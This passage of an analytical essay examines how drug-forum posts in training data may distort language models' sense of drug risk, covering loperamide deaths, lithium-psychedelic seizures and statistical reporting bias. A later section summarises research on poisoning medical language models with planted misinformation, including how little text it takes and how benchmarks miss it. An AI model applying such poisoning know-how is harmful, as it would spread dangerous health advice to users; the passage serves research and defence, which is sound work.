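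The totals are therefore correct, but they do not show that loperamide caused 252 deaths, because each report describes a suspected reaction. Schifano and Chiappini, discussing similar European data, warn that several people may report the same case and that another drug or illness may be responsible. Their European search found a very similar proportion, 94 deaths among 434 patients, but some of the same deaths probably appear in both databases, which weakens the confirmation. Drug companies sent in about two-thirds of the European loperamide reports, many of them from North America.

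Other counts are much lower, partly because they differ in scope. The FDA knew of ten deaths when it issued its 2016 warning, according to CADCA's *FDA Warns about Serious Heart Problems with High Doses* (2016), a notice from an American anti-drug coalition. That figure covered only heart problems, and the FDA's database search, described in Swank, Wu and colleagues' *Adverse event detection using the FDA post-marketing drug safety surveillance system* (2017), stopped in December 2015, before reports peaked.

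| Source of the count | Period | Deaths | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA warning, in CADCA | 39 years to 2016 | 10 | Reported heart problems |
| FDA database, in Schifano and Chiappini | 1977–2018 | 252 | Reports mentioning abuse or misuse |
| European database, in Schifano and Chiappini | 2005–2017 | 94 | Patients with misuse, dependence or withdrawal |
| US poison centres, in Patel and colleagues | 2010–2022 | 59 | Cases with loperamide as the likeliest cause; 33 involved abuse |

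The poison-centre count has the most careful assessment of cause. Reviewers judged loperamide "undoubtedly" or "probably" responsible for 37 of the 59 deaths, and the judgement was missing for most of the rest. But the count leaves out deaths that nobody reported to a poison centre. *Loperamide-Related Deaths in North Carolina* (Bishop-Freeman, Feaster and colleagues, 2016) examined 21 cases, and pathologists had implicated loperamide in 19 of the deaths. Routine drug screens do not detect loperamide, so medical examiners elsewhere may have missed it.

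### How reporting bias changes the apparent risk

Official records miss deaths, and forums probably miss far more. The reporting-bias formula shows how much this can matter. With *p* as the chance of dying in one episode of drug use, and *d* and *s* as the chances that a death and a survival lead to a post, the apparent death rate among posted accounts is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*s*)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose one episode in 1,000 is fatal, one death in 1,000 leads to a post, and survivors write about one episode in 50. A million episodes would then produce 1,000 deaths, but the forum would receive only one account of a death and 19,980 accounts from survivors. The apparent death rate would be about one in 20,000, a twentieth of the true rate.

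If we rearrange the formula, the odds of death in the posts equal the true odds multiplied by *d*/*s*, which is one twentieth in this example. This ratio does not depend on the number of posts, so training a model on a larger collection does not correct the bias. With ten million episodes, ten of the 199,810 accounts would describe deaths, and the apparent rate would be the same.

A small collection of accounts may not include any deaths. At these invented rates, a researcher who gathered 1,290 accounts would have about a 6% chance of finding at least one that described a death. If people were equally likely to post about deaths and survivals, the chance would be about 72%.

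The bias reverses when *d* is larger than *s*, as may have happened with online reports of seizures after people combined lithium with psychedelics. Official databases are also biased in this direction. Deaths make up 21% of the FDA's reports of loperamide abuse and misuse, but the risk of dying per episode of misuse is probably far lower, because few people tell a regulator that nothing happened. It is probably also higher than a reader would infer from forum posts, which leaves a very wide range.

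Nobody has measured *p*, *d* or *s* for loperamide. The claim that forums under-reported the deaths is an inference, based mainly on the fact that the people who died could not post. Daniulaityte and colleagues studied why and how people used the drug, and did not set out to trace deaths. To measure under-reporting directly, researchers would start with deaths that medical examiners had confirmed and search the forums for any mention of each one.

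### Why truthful users can mislead

If each episode carries a one in 1,000 risk of death, a person has about a 90% chance of surviving 100 episodes (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905). If 1,000 people each set out to take the drug 100 times, about 95 of them would die. The other 905 could all truthfully report on a forum that they had survived 100 episodes. They would be the most experienced members of the discussion, and other people would have good reason to trust them.

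Someone who decided in advance to log 100 episodes of use and survived them all could rule out only a risk of death above about 3% per episode at the 95% confidence level. First-person forum accounts are even weaker evidence, because only survivors write them, whether the drug is harmless or kills one user in ten.

This calculation assumes that everyone faces the same risk with each dose, which is unlikely with loperamide. Schifano and Chiappini list factors that make a dangerous heart rhythm more likely, including older age, inherited long QT syndrome, abnormal blood salt levels and certain other medicines. People who can take the drug for years may be less vulnerable than the newcomers who read their advice.

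What a forum records also depends on when users post. Palkar and Kothari's patient had taken large amounts every day for about three years before he fainted and went to hospital. If he had posted a month earlier, he might have described three years of success. VICE's *The Over-the-Counter Medicine Driving Junkies Wild—and Stopping Their Hearts* describes a similar but much faster case. Chris, a 26-year-old who took loperamide while trying to stop using heroin, felt "wonderful" at first but had chest pains and an irregular heartbeat by the third day.

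Knowing about deaths did not always make people doubt their own safety. Matt, a daily user whom VICE interviewed, said he knew of more than 13 deaths and urged others to avoid the drug, but he considered his own use safe because he watched how much he took. His care may well have lowered his risk, but he couldn't work out by how much from the fact that he had survived.

### Fewer accounts of drug combinations

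Both problems become worse when people combine drugs, because each combination has fewer users and so fewer accounts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a combination kills one person in 100 and that people take it 10,000 times. At the posting rates used above, about 100 people die, survivors write about 198 accounts, and there is roughly a 90% chance that nobody posts about any of the deaths. In that case, a reader of the accounts could not distinguish the combination from a harmless one, although it is ten times as dangerous as the drug in the first example.

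Someone who posts about a death can warn others only if they know what the person took. Even hospital tests may miss loperamide. Bhandari and colleagues treated a 27-year-old woman whose partner had found her barely breathing with a bottle of loperamide beside her, and her urine screen was negative for opioids. A friend who knows about only one of two drugs may blame the wrong one. When combined sedatives stop someone's breathing, the people nearby may think the person is asleep.

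Patel and colleagues found that 28 of the 59 poison-centre deaths involved at least one other substance, most often a benzodiazepine (a type of sedative) or alcohol. Cases with several substances were almost six times as likely to end in death as cases with loperamide alone, but this difference doesn't measure how much danger a second drug adds, because the two groups also differed in other ways. About 31% of the cases with several substances were suspected suicides, compared with 5% of the loperamide-only cases, and nearly half of the loperamide-only cases involved children under six, most of whom came to little or no harm.

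None of these studies tested whether language models absorb these distorted death rates. But for an unusual drug combination, almost all the accounts in the training data may come from survivors.

### Online mentions and death records

Researchers have measured how often people mention drug deaths online, but a low percentage of posts mentioning deaths does not by itself prove that some deaths were never posted about. Many posts are about pain relief or cravings, so the percentage could be low even if every death led to a post.

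Black, Margolin and colleagues (2020), in *Online Conversation Monitoring to Understand the Opioid Epidemic*, coded a sample of American posts from 2015 to 2018 about fentanyl, hydrocodone, oxycodone and oxymorphone. Of the 24,837 relevant posts, 2.15% mentioned a death and 1.53% an overdose. In *Web-Based Discussion and Illicit Street Sales of Tapentadol and Oxycodone in Australia*, under 1% of posts about either opioid discussed an overdose, and under 1% discussed a death.

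Black and colleagues found that the odds of a post mentioning a fentanyl death were about five times higher on social media, such as Twitter, than on blogs and forums, including Reddit. The odds of a post mentioning addiction were about four times higher on blogs and forums. They suggest that people prefer to discuss stigmatised behaviour under a pseudonym, while deaths provoke strong public reactions. Their software could not collect posts from Bluelight, so the results may not apply there.

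This is some of the best evidence that death gets less attention on forums than elsewhere online, but it doesn't show that either kind of site reflects the true number of deaths. Black and colleagues estimated that about 94,000 posts mentioned a fentanyl death and 43,000 mentioned a fentanyl overdose, although most overdoses are not fatal. A single death can prompt thousands of posts, so social media may exaggerate some risks that forums understate.

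The volume of posts is also a poor guide to the number of deaths. US deaths involving opioids rose about 13%, from 42,249 in 2016 to 47,600 in 2017, while the estimated volume of fentanyl posts rose more than tenfold in late 2017 and 2018. The periods differ and the deaths include other opioids, but the gap is too large for posts to have simply followed deaths. Black and colleagues note that public awareness campaigns about fentanyl were running at the time.

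*Large-Scale Online Conversations About Public Health* (2026), a Virginia Tech dissertation, compares online discussions with mortality records more directly. It uses language models to extract causal statements from ten years of online drug discussions and sort them into themes, then tests statistically whether changes in the themes coincided with or preceded changes in overdose deaths, nationally and by state and drug. The dissertation concludes that online discussions reflect and anticipate trends in the overdose crisis.

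That conclusion could hold even if deaths were severely under-reported. A rise in posts about withdrawal could predict a rise in deaths that no post mentioned. Loperamide may be an example, since forum discussions showed that people were using the drug in a new way years before the FDA's warning. Researchers could have learned something useful by tracking the number of posts, even though a person reading them for advice could have come away reassured.

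### Memorial threads and news links

Other people can still report deaths on forums. Members mourning someone in a memorial thread may say which drugs were involved, friends may post a warning, and members may share a news story. In the invented example of a million episodes, if such posts made deaths ten times as likely to appear, ten of the forum's 19,990 accounts would describe deaths. The apparent risk would then be half the true risk instead of a twentieth.

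Memorial threads are probably an uneven record of deaths. A death appears only if someone connects the dead person with a username, and a grieving family may not know the cause or want to publish it. If a post reads only "we lost him last week", readers get no warning about a drug.

Erowid's *Loperamide* page mentions "some cases of cardiac problems" at many times the clinical dose, and links to press coverage about people using the drug in place of painkillers. News stories can give a cause of death and quote a doctor, but a link is easy to overlook. The page also lists experience reports with titles such as "Feelings of Wellbeing, Slight Euphoria" and "The Forgotten Opioid". Visitors can see the warning and the list of reports together, but a web crawler saves each page as a separate document, so a model could learn from a favourable report without the warning.

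Removing duplicates from training data could weaken the correction further. If fifty websites carry the same news story about a death, the software may keep only one copy, but it would keep fifty survivors' accounts because each person wrote a different one.

Loperamide is now a relatively easy case for a language model, since the FDA's warnings and many medical articles describe the danger. But old forum posts recommending the drug are still online. A post from 2010 could not have linked to a warning from 2016, and unless its author or a moderator has since changed it, a crawler will copy it today without any warning.

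## Lithium with psychedelics, a danger that online reports revealed

People who took LSD or psilocybin (the active drug in magic mushrooms) while on lithium, a medicine for bipolar disorder, described seizures online years before any researcher counted them. Their reports revealed a danger missing from the medical literature. They also probably made the seizures look more common than they are, whereas forum accounts of loperamide probably made that drug look safer than it was.

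Lithium is the standard drug for preventing relapses of bipolar disorder, which involves episodes of mania and, more often, depression. Trials of psilocybin for depression have received enthusiastic press coverage, but they usually exclude people with bipolar disorder. In *Classic Psychedelic Coadministration with Lithium, but Not Lamotrigine, is Associated with Seizures*, Nayak, Gukasyan and colleagues (2021) worried that these patients would read the coverage and treat themselves while still taking their medication.

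### Evidence before 2021

The earlier clinical evidence came from interviews. Bonson and Murphy (1996) interviewed ten people who had taken LSD while on an antidepressant or lithium, and asked how the experience compared with their earlier trips. All three lithium users described stronger effects. One heard self-critical voices and couldn't form words, neither of which had happened to him before. None of the three accounts mentions a seizure. Nayak and colleagues count only two lithium users in this study, perhaps because the third also took imipramine, an older antidepressant.

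Bonson summarised the results for a psychedelics newsletter in *National Institute of Mental Health researcher studies co-administration of antidepressants and entheogens* (1997). She wrote that people on lithium had a stronger response to LSD, "usually to an unpleasant degree". Readers would not have learned from this that the combination could put them in intensive care.

Erowid was already receiving worse accounts. In *Induced a Seizure*, Kris (2006) describes taking LSD as a student in 2000 while on lithium. She had prolonged seizures and spent three days in intensive care. She suspected the combination of the two drugs, and thought cold medicine had raised her lithium level. The hospital recorded an LSD overdose, so anyone counting hospital diagnoses would have missed lithium's possible role.

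Erowid's undated *LSD Interactions* page, which draws partly on first-hand reports, rates the combination of lithium and LSD "Dangerous". It mentions life-threatening seizures and at least one death.

### Sixty-two reports on lithium

In August 2020 Nayak and colleagues searched Erowid, eight subreddits and the experience reports on Shroomery (a site about psychedelic mushrooms) for posts that mentioned both a mood stabiliser and a classic psychedelic, such as LSD, psilocybin or DMT. They kept posts in which people described their own experience or one they had witnessed, and left out microdoses, which are too small to have much noticeable effect. Only lithium and lamotrigine, an epilepsy drug that doctors also prescribe for bipolar disorder, had enough reports to analyse. Nayak assigned each report to one of six outcomes and Gukasyan reviewed his choices.

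| Outcome described | With lithium (62 reports) | With lamotrigine (34 reports) |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure | 29 (47%) | 0 |
| Bad trip without a seizure | 11 (18%) | 0 |
| Stronger psychedelic effects | 12 (19%) | 3 (9%) |
| Weaker psychedelic effects | 0 | 6 (18%) |
| No psychedelic effect | 5 (8%) | 3 (9%) |
| No influence mentioned | 5 (8%) | 22 (65%) |

About 39% of the lithium reports (roughly 24) mentioned an ambulance or a hospital, so at least five of the 29 seizure reports mentioned neither.

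Nayak and colleagues call online reports low-quality evidence. They could not verify the accounts, one person could have posted under several names, and few posts gave a lithium dose. Kris remembered little of her seizures and said they began within five minutes of taking LSD, much sooner than the drug normally takes effect. Two of the six authors, who go by Earth and Fire Erowid, work for the organisation that runs Erowid, so they know the collection well but have an interest in showing it is useful.

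### The comparison with lamotrigine

The lithium reports alone would have been hard to interpret, because people may be more likely to write about an emergency than an ordinary trip. But none of the lamotrigine reports described a seizure, even though they came from the same sites and the people writing them had the same reasons to mention one. If the choice of medicine made no difference, the chance of all 29 seizures falling among the lithium reports would be less than one in a million.

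Suppose a seizure is *r* times as likely to lead to a post as a trip without one. As with deaths from loperamide, the odds of a seizure among the posts equal the true odds multiplied by *r*. If *r* is the same for both medicines, it cancels out in the comparison:

(*r* × true odds with lithium) / (*r* × true odds with lamotrigine) = true odds with lithium / true odds with lamotrigine

Overreporting would therefore exaggerate both risks but leave their ratio unchanged. The lamotrigine group is too small to give an exact ratio. With no seizures in 34 reports, the true seizure rate among such reports could still be as high as 8% (at 95% confidence). Even then, the odds of a seizure would be more than nine times as high in the lithium reports.

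LSD was also more common in the lithium reports (55 of 62) than in the lamotrigine reports (22 of 34), and it may cause more seizures than psilocybin. Blond and Schindler (2023), in *Case report*, cite poison-centre records in which 4% of LSD cases and under 1% of psilocybin cases involved seizures. But among the LSD reports alone, seizures still occurred in 27 of the 55 lithium reports and none of the 22 lamotrigine reports. Other drugs don't explain the difference either. When Nayak and colleagues removed the 18 lithium reports that mentioned another psychoactive drug, the share with seizures rose to about 55%.

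A harder problem is that lamotrigine prevents seizures, so almost any medicine might look dangerous beside it. Nayak responded in an interview with Psychedelic Health (2021) that only about 2% of all Erowid reports even contain the word "seizure", so the lithium reports stand out from the whole collection as well. This second comparison is useful, although Erowid covers many drugs besides psychedelics. He also mentioned four people who had taken both lithium and lamotrigine, one of whom had a seizure. This adds little because, according to the paper, that person had also taken Syrian rue, a plant that acts as an MAO inhibitor.

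Nayak and colleagues had no medical histories, so they couldn't tell whether the lithium users were already prone to seizures. Blond and Schindler cite a survey in which nine of 613 people who had used psychedelics reported a related seizure, and five of those nine had a history of epilepsy. Pre-existing epilepsy could make the lithium result more striking, since people with epilepsy are more likely to take lamotrigine, and r/Epilepsy was one of the subreddits searched.

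Bipolar disorder alone also seems an unlikely explanation. PsyPost's *Scientists are beginning to unravel the effects of psilocybin mushrooms* describes a survey of 541 people with bipolar disorder who had taken psilocybin. Eighteen of them, about 3%, had used emergency services during a trip or in the following two weeks. That is far below the 39% in the lithium reports, although the survey respondents were volunteers and most of the lithium reports involved LSD rather than psilocybin.

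The value of *r* may still differ between the two medicines. Both Reddit posts that Nayak and colleagues quote come from threads about combining lithium with LSD, one titled "Lithium and lsd?". Such a question invites replies from people who had a seizure, while someone who had a normal trip may not answer. If lithium had a worse reputation than lamotrigine, its threads may have attracted more bad experiences, and *r* would not fully cancel out.

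### How posting habits can exaggerate a risk

The 47% is a share of posts, so it doesn't estimate a person's risk. If the true risk of a seizure were 5%, the same share would appear if seizures were about 17 times as likely to be posted as trips without one:

(0.47 / 0.53) / (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 17

Suppose 10,000 people took the combination and 500 of them had a seizure. If about 6% of those 500 and 0.35% of the others wrote about it, they would produce the 29 seizure reports and 33 other reports in the study. These posting rates are invented but plausible. The same reports could also come from a true risk of 20% if people who had seizures were 3.5 times as likely to post as the others, or from a risk of 1% if they were about 87 times as likely. Unless researchers measure this ratio, they can't use the reports to tell which risk is correct, though even a 1% risk would be a good reason to avoid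 the combination.

Readers can easily mistake a share of posts for a share of people. One summary of the scoping review *Do classic psychedelics increase the risk of seizures?* gives the seizure rate as 47% of "62 patients" who combined the drugs, with the caveat that the reports are unverified. A language model trained on sentences like this could put a user's chance of a seizure at nearly one in two.

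Some seizures also go unreported. Blond and Schindler describe a 31-year-old man with epilepsy whose brain implant detected 32 long episodes of abnormal activity on the day he ate psychedelic mushrooms, compared with no more than two on a usual day. The five it recorded in full were all seizures, but he had mistaken the sensations for part of the high. Convulsions are more obvious, but someone has to be there to see them, and any witnesses may have taken the same drug.

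### Who lives to write the report

Kris began to feel unwell and went to a friend's room, where people saw her collapse. She later reconstructed the episode from what others told her and the ambulance report. She wrote her account three years after the seizures, by which time a neurologist had cleared her. Erowid (2019) published a report by another woman, who had a seizure on LSD and lithium in 2011, when she was 19. She wrote that "seizures are no joke", but also that it had been "a good time".

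Both women survived and had an unusual experience to report. If Kris had died, friends who knew about the LSD might not have known to mention her lithium prescription.

People do sometimes report deaths online, as Erowid's interactions page suggests. But Nayak and colleagues had no separate category for deaths, and their 62 reports can't show how often the combination kills. A collection of posts could greatly exaggerate the risk of seizures and still omit nearly every death.

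### What researchers and regulators have added

Doctors and regulators took up the warning quickly, but researchers have added little new evidence. In 2022, *Adverse experiences resulting in emergency medical treatment seeking*, a paper on LSD emergencies, described lithium as having "recently emerged as a drug of major concern". *Drug–drug interactions involving classic psychedelics* (Halman, Kong and colleagues, 2024) is a systematic review, but its only evidence on lithium was Bonson and Murphy's interviews and reports from the internet. No trial appears to have tested the combination, and one would be hard to justify now.

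Psychiatric Times' *Psilocybin* (2026), a guide for clinicians, calls lithium "perhaps the most critical drug-drug interaction" and strongly advises against the combination. It cites only the study by Nayak and colleagues for this.

Two American states that allow supervised psilocybin sessions treat lithium use as a reason to exclude people. Under the Oregon Health Authority's *Client Information Form* rule, as it stood in January 2025, anyone who has taken lithium in the past 30 days may not take part. Only two other answers on the form lead to automatic exclusion, one about thoughts of harming oneself or others and one about psychosis. In New Mexico, a committee of the Medical Psilocybin Advisory Board recommended the same 30-day limit in *Tier 4* (2026). A medication table from the board labels lithium "Highest concern" and places lamotrigine in a much lower tier, mainly because it may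 block psilocybin's effects.

A developer checking the warning against medical and government pages would now find several that include it. But the state documents cite no studies, and the clinicians' guide relies on the same 62 online reports. These pages show that experts take the danger seriously, but they don't independently confirm it.

Even some specialist drug references were slow to include the combination. In early 2025, TripSit still listed lithium on a project page among the substances to be added to its chart. According to the same page, TripSit changes its database only when there is a reliable source, so edited references like this may have to wait for researchers to publish what forum members have been describing for years.

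### What a model would lose without the posts

Erowid published Kris's account 15 years before Nayak and colleagues published their count. It was an early warning, but establishing a pattern required collecting other reports, because this was a single case with several possible causes.

A model trained in early 2021 on medical journals and no drug sites could have learned from Bonson and Murphy that lithium intensifies LSD. It would probably have learned nothing about seizures from combining the two, because that warning was in the forum text.

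Even some later medical reviews would not have filled the gap. In *Psychedelics, epilepsy, and seizures*, Freidel, Kreuder and colleagues (2024) found 701 papers and included 11, none of them about lithium. They accepted only case reports and clinical trials, which ruled out a study of online posts. They concluded that, overall, psychedelics tended to be safe under clinical supervision. A model that relied on their review could repeat this conclusion to someone on lithium without warning them about the combination.

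Erowid bans unapproved AI training, and 16 of the 62 lithium reports came from the site. A developer who obeyed the ban would lose those originals, although Nayak and colleagues reproduced the text of every report in a supplement to their paper. The loss would matter less for lithium today than for a combination that only a few users have described so far, because medical pages now repeat the lithium warning.

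Keeping the posts also carries a risk, because some of the writers responded by giving up lithium. Kris stopped taking it a month after her seizures, though she says her doctor had misdiagnosed her. A Reddit user who had wandered into traffic on LSD ended a warning with "As such, I no longer take lithium." The 19-year-old planned to try LSD again once she was off lithium.

Someone with bipolar disorder who stops lithium to take a psychedelic could relapse. Nayak and colleagues say there is too little information to recommend tapering off lithium to reduce the seizure risk. A model trained on these posts could learn both a sound warning about the combination and dangerous advice about how to avoid it.

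## Medical misinformation planted in training data

Drug forums make up only a small part of any large training corpus, so their errors matter only if a small amount of text can change a model's health advice. Alber, Yang and colleagues tested this in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Nature Medicine, 2025) and found that a very small amount of misinformation was enough. They used deliberately false text, while most forum posts are sincere, so the study gives only a rough idea of how forum posts might affect a model.

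### One token in 100,000

The neurosurgeon Eric Oermann and his team at the hospital system NYU Langone added AI-written medical misinformation to the Pile, a widely used public corpus. One example, according to NYU Langone, was a fake study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. When misinformation made up 0.001% of the training text, harmful completions rose by 4.8%, according to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. The prompts were adversarial, so the figure doesn't show how often someone asking an ordinary question would get a harmful answer.

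The altered models scored as well as before on standard tests, including the open benchmarks that developers use to evaluate medical models. If five questions in a test of 1,000 concern the affected topic, a model that gets all five wrong loses only half a percentage point. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, found something similar when they changed 1.8% of a model's training text to run ten experiments at once. The model learned much of what they had planted, but its overall performance barely changed. A model could therefore pass a medical exam and still have learned bad advice about a few drug combinations.

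Alber and colleagues had more success with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links, such as between a drug and the disease it treats. Their software compared the models' answers with these links and caught 91.9% of the harmful content. About one in five of its warnings was a false alarm. The review reports that 81.3% of the warnings were correct, but its combined F1 score of 85.7% implies a figure closer to 80%.

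A check like this would probably work less well on advice learned from forums. The Hyperreal passage on oxycodone left out the danger to breathing, but it contains no false link for the software to catch. The software might also have flagged the true warning about lithium and LSD until medical journals reported it.

### How much text it takes

By the earlier estimate, Erowid's reports would make up slightly more than 0.001% of the web documents in Olmo 3's pretraining mix, so size alone doesn't rule out an effect from drug sites. But the reports cover hundreds of drugs, and nobody has shown that most of the reports are wrong. The estimate is also a share of documents, while Alber and colleagues counted tokens.

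The percentage of poisoned documents may be the wrong measure. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) cites work by Souly and colleagues suggesting that the number of documents needed to poison a model stays nearly constant as the training data grows. If so, adding more text on other subjects would not by itself make a fixed set of forum posts harmless.

Two studies that trained existing models on invented facts suggest how many documents it takes for a model to accept a false claim. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), Qwen3-8B accepted 8% of false facts after seeing one document about each, 28% after 100 documents and 32% after 500. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that models typically began to accept a false fact after 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, with less plausible facts needing more. The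 results differ because the studies used different facts and measures of belief. Both studies also presented the false text in concentrated form, whereas pretraining scatters it among billions of unrelated pages.

Language models retain less from text that appears only a few times in their training data. Bordt and Pawelczyk added test questions and their answers to pretraining data and found that four copies raised the model's score on those questions by about one percentage point, while 144 copies raised it by 19. So one forum poster's mistake would probably have little effect on a model, but a myth that hundreds of posters repeat could persist.

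### How forum posts differ from planted text

Planted misinformation pushes in one direction, while forum members make different mistakes and argue about them. Krestnikov's experiments suggest that this matters. He trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then measured how much probability the model gave to the correct solution, as a share of the total for that solution and every wrong one his program could have generated:

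share = *P*(correct) / (*P*(correct) + sum of *P*(wrong))

A model that copied the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. With random errors, the largest model in the main experiment, at 86 million parameters, scored 59%, so it had partly filtered the errors out. When the wrong answers all followed one consistent false rule, models of every size scored between 43.5% and 48.8%. Krestnikov attributes the scores below 50% to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter, and concludes that the models did not filter out the false rule at all. One other false rule, which changed only the first step of a calculation, gave a score above 50%, so models can sometimes filter out a consistent error.

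If models treat drug advice the same way, posters' varied mistakes would partly cancel out, but a myth many of them share would not. Deaths missing from the data would be even harder to correct for, because the model would have few or no accounts to weigh against those of survivors. These predictions extrapolate from arithmetic to drug use, and Krestnikov did not test omissions.

Forums also contain corrections, so they should be less harmful than text written to deceive. However, processing Reddit threads with rules like Dolma's would weaken that protection.

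Writing style may offer another protection. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained models on conflicting biographies of invented people, some written like newspaper articles and others like social media posts. LLaMA-2 7B gave more probability to the newspaper version 61% of the time, and Pythia-6.9B did so 77% of the time. Models also favoured correctly spelled text. Li and colleagues concluded that models favour features of text that has tended to agree with the rest of their training data. A clinic's page on a well-known drug combination should therefore have an advantage over a misspelled forum post that contradicts it. For a new drug with no clinic page, the model may have no such source to favour.

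*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review of risks to health systems, says that ordinary inaccurate or outdated web text can bias models much as poisoned text does. That is plausible, but Alber and colleagues tested only misinformation written to poison training data.

### How a model can learn which sources to trust

A model that learned to discount unreliable sources could be trained on forums without absorbing everything in them. Experiments published in 2023 and 2024 provide early evidence, from artificial data, that this can happen.

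In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. They then trained a model on statements about who each alias was, along with questions and answers about those people. Each statement began with one of two random strings, one used only for true statements and the other only for false ones. The model could learn which was which only from the answers. For example, if an answer describes xyz as a queen, xyz could be Cleopatra but not Socrates.

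In a second round of training, the model read statements about new aliases, with no questions to check them against. It learned more from statements with the reliable string, although the researchers had not instructed it to do this and doing so did not improve its score in that round. The effect was small and first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters. In one test, the model did even better on statements with a string it had never seen, which the researchers could not explain.

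They also tested strings that were not perfectly reliable. When a string was a correct guide 95% of the time, the model relied more on the string than on whether a particular statement agreed with the answers. This could be a problem with drug forums, because a model that learns to trust a site that is usually right about side effects might also trust its rare fatal mistakes.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied how useless text crowds out facts. They trained models on invented biographies and found that mixing in seven tokens of junk for every useful one cut the amount of useful knowledge a model could store 20-fold. Marking each useful passage with a special token, like putting "wikipedia.org" in front of a Wikipedia article, reduced the loss to twofold. The model learned to prioritise the marked text without being told it was useful. However, Krasheninnikov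 and colleagues point out that text counted as useful in this experiment because its subjects came up often, not because it agreed with other text. A model could use the same signal to learn the myths popular on a forum more efficiently.

### Source labels in real training runs

Web corpora usually record each page's address, but developers normally train models on the text alone. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's domain name before its text for the first 90% of training. They left the names out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched one trained normally on 240 billion.

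The labels also gave users some control over the finished model. It answered 60.9% of a set of commonsense questions correctly when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% when the prompt began with the address of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts. A developer might be able to steer a model towards what it had learned from medical sites in the same way, but Gao and colleagues did not try this with health questions or study whether the effect lasts through post-training.

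Replacing each domain name with a random string improved overall performance just as much, so the improvement isn't evidence that the labels taught the model which websites are accurate. The labels seem to help by marking which pages belong together. The model may then learn to favour useful groups of pages, but Gao and colleagues offer this only as one of two possible explanations.

Later work has refined the method. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that a model trained on 60 billion tokens with detailed labels matched the performance that normally took 100 billion, while broad labels made no noticeable difference. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a large open model, was trained with a description of content type, language, domain and source before each example. The content types include "Code", "Book", "Paper" and "Web". "Web" would cover both Bluelight and a hospital's website, so only the more specific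 labels could help a model tell them apart.

Even a well-labelled model may not act on what it knows. The best evidence comes from studies that name the source in the prompt, which test how a model uses sources and not how it learned from them:

| Study | What the models had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?* | Choose between conflicting facts from invented sources | Preferred governments, then newspapers, then individuals and social media; repetition could reverse the order |
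| Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* | Revise an answer after hearing a news site's claim | Near chance at giving more weight to reliable sites; popularity counted about twice as much as reliability |
| Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test* | Ignore untrustworthy documents | Often copied them; trusted Reddit more than other unreliable sources |

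The first two results are compatible, because a model can recognise that a government agency is a better source than a social media user and still fail to tell a careful news site from a careless one. Drug sites probably require the second kind of judgement, since an edited TripSit page and an unanswered forum post are both informal web text by volunteers. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that newer and larger models were no better at weighing sources, although they were better at accepting claims that moved them closer to the truth. In Ahdritz and Kleiman's test, models could correctly say which sources were better but often failed to apply that judgement. Models that reasoned step by step did better.

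Labels are also limited in a more basic way, because identifying a page as drug forum text doesn't add the deaths that nobody posted there. To correct for those deaths, a model would have to learn from other text that forums under-report them, and then apply that knowledge to a particular drug combination.

### The missing experiment

The direct way to measure the influence of forums would be to train two models from the same starting weights, on the same text in the same order, except that one corpus would have other text in place of the drug-forum pages. If the replacement were medical articles, researchers couldn't tell whether a change came from losing the forums or from gaining the articles. Posts of similar length from forums on other subjects would be a better match. But those posts may sound just as confident, so researchers would also need a third model, with ordinary web pages as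 the replacement, to detect any effect of the forum style itself.

Researchers already have most of the materials. Three open corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and DCLM, include the web addresses of their pages, so a program could find those from Bluelight or Hyperreal. Dolma's Reddit collection could supply any drug subreddits that passed its filters. Researchers would need Erowid's permission to use its reports.

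Bordt and Pawelczyk provide a template for a drug-forum experiment. They retrained the small open model OLMo-2-1B on 210 billion tokens with their ten changes and compared it with the original. The changes barely interfered with one another, so such an experiment could share a training run with unrelated ones. They also released software for adding experiments to partly trained OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 models, which takes much less compute than training from scratch. However, text introduced late in training has more influence, so a short extra run on forum posts would probably exaggerate their effect.

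Scoring the models is harder, because a death rate requires both a count of deaths and an estimate of how often people take the combination. A first test could avoid exact rates by using pairs in which one combination is clearly more dangerous. For example, MDMA is more dangerous with moclobemide than with an SSRI. Researchers would need to fix the ranking in advance from death records, clinical evidence and surveys of use. If they relied on forum accounts, models that had learned the forums' bias would score better.

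Small pretrained models are poor at conversation, so it would be better to compare the probabilities they assign to statements than to grade their advice. *Layer of Truth* (2025) measures belief by comparing a model's preference for true and false endings to a sentence, and it varies the share of false text in training. A forum experiment could do both, with endings that call a drug combination deadly or low-risk, and corpora with no forum text, the usual amount and ten times as much.

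The pattern of changes would help separate the three explanations for faulty advice. If models repeat false claims, the forum-trained model should do worse mainly on drug combinations that posters share a myth about. If the cause is reporting bias, it should underrate the danger of combinations that cause deaths nobody posts about, and perhaps overrate the danger of those with frightening effects that people usually survive, such as lithium with LSD. If the cause is tone, it should be more reassuring about almost all combinations, including those that are low-risk.

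The test would also have to be large. Suppose 20% of one model's answers were dangerous and 25% of the other's. Researchers would need about 1,100 independent answers from each model to detect that difference four times out of five at the usual 5% significance level. Answers about the same few combinations are not independent, and two training runs can differ by chance, so the test would also need many combinations and several runs.

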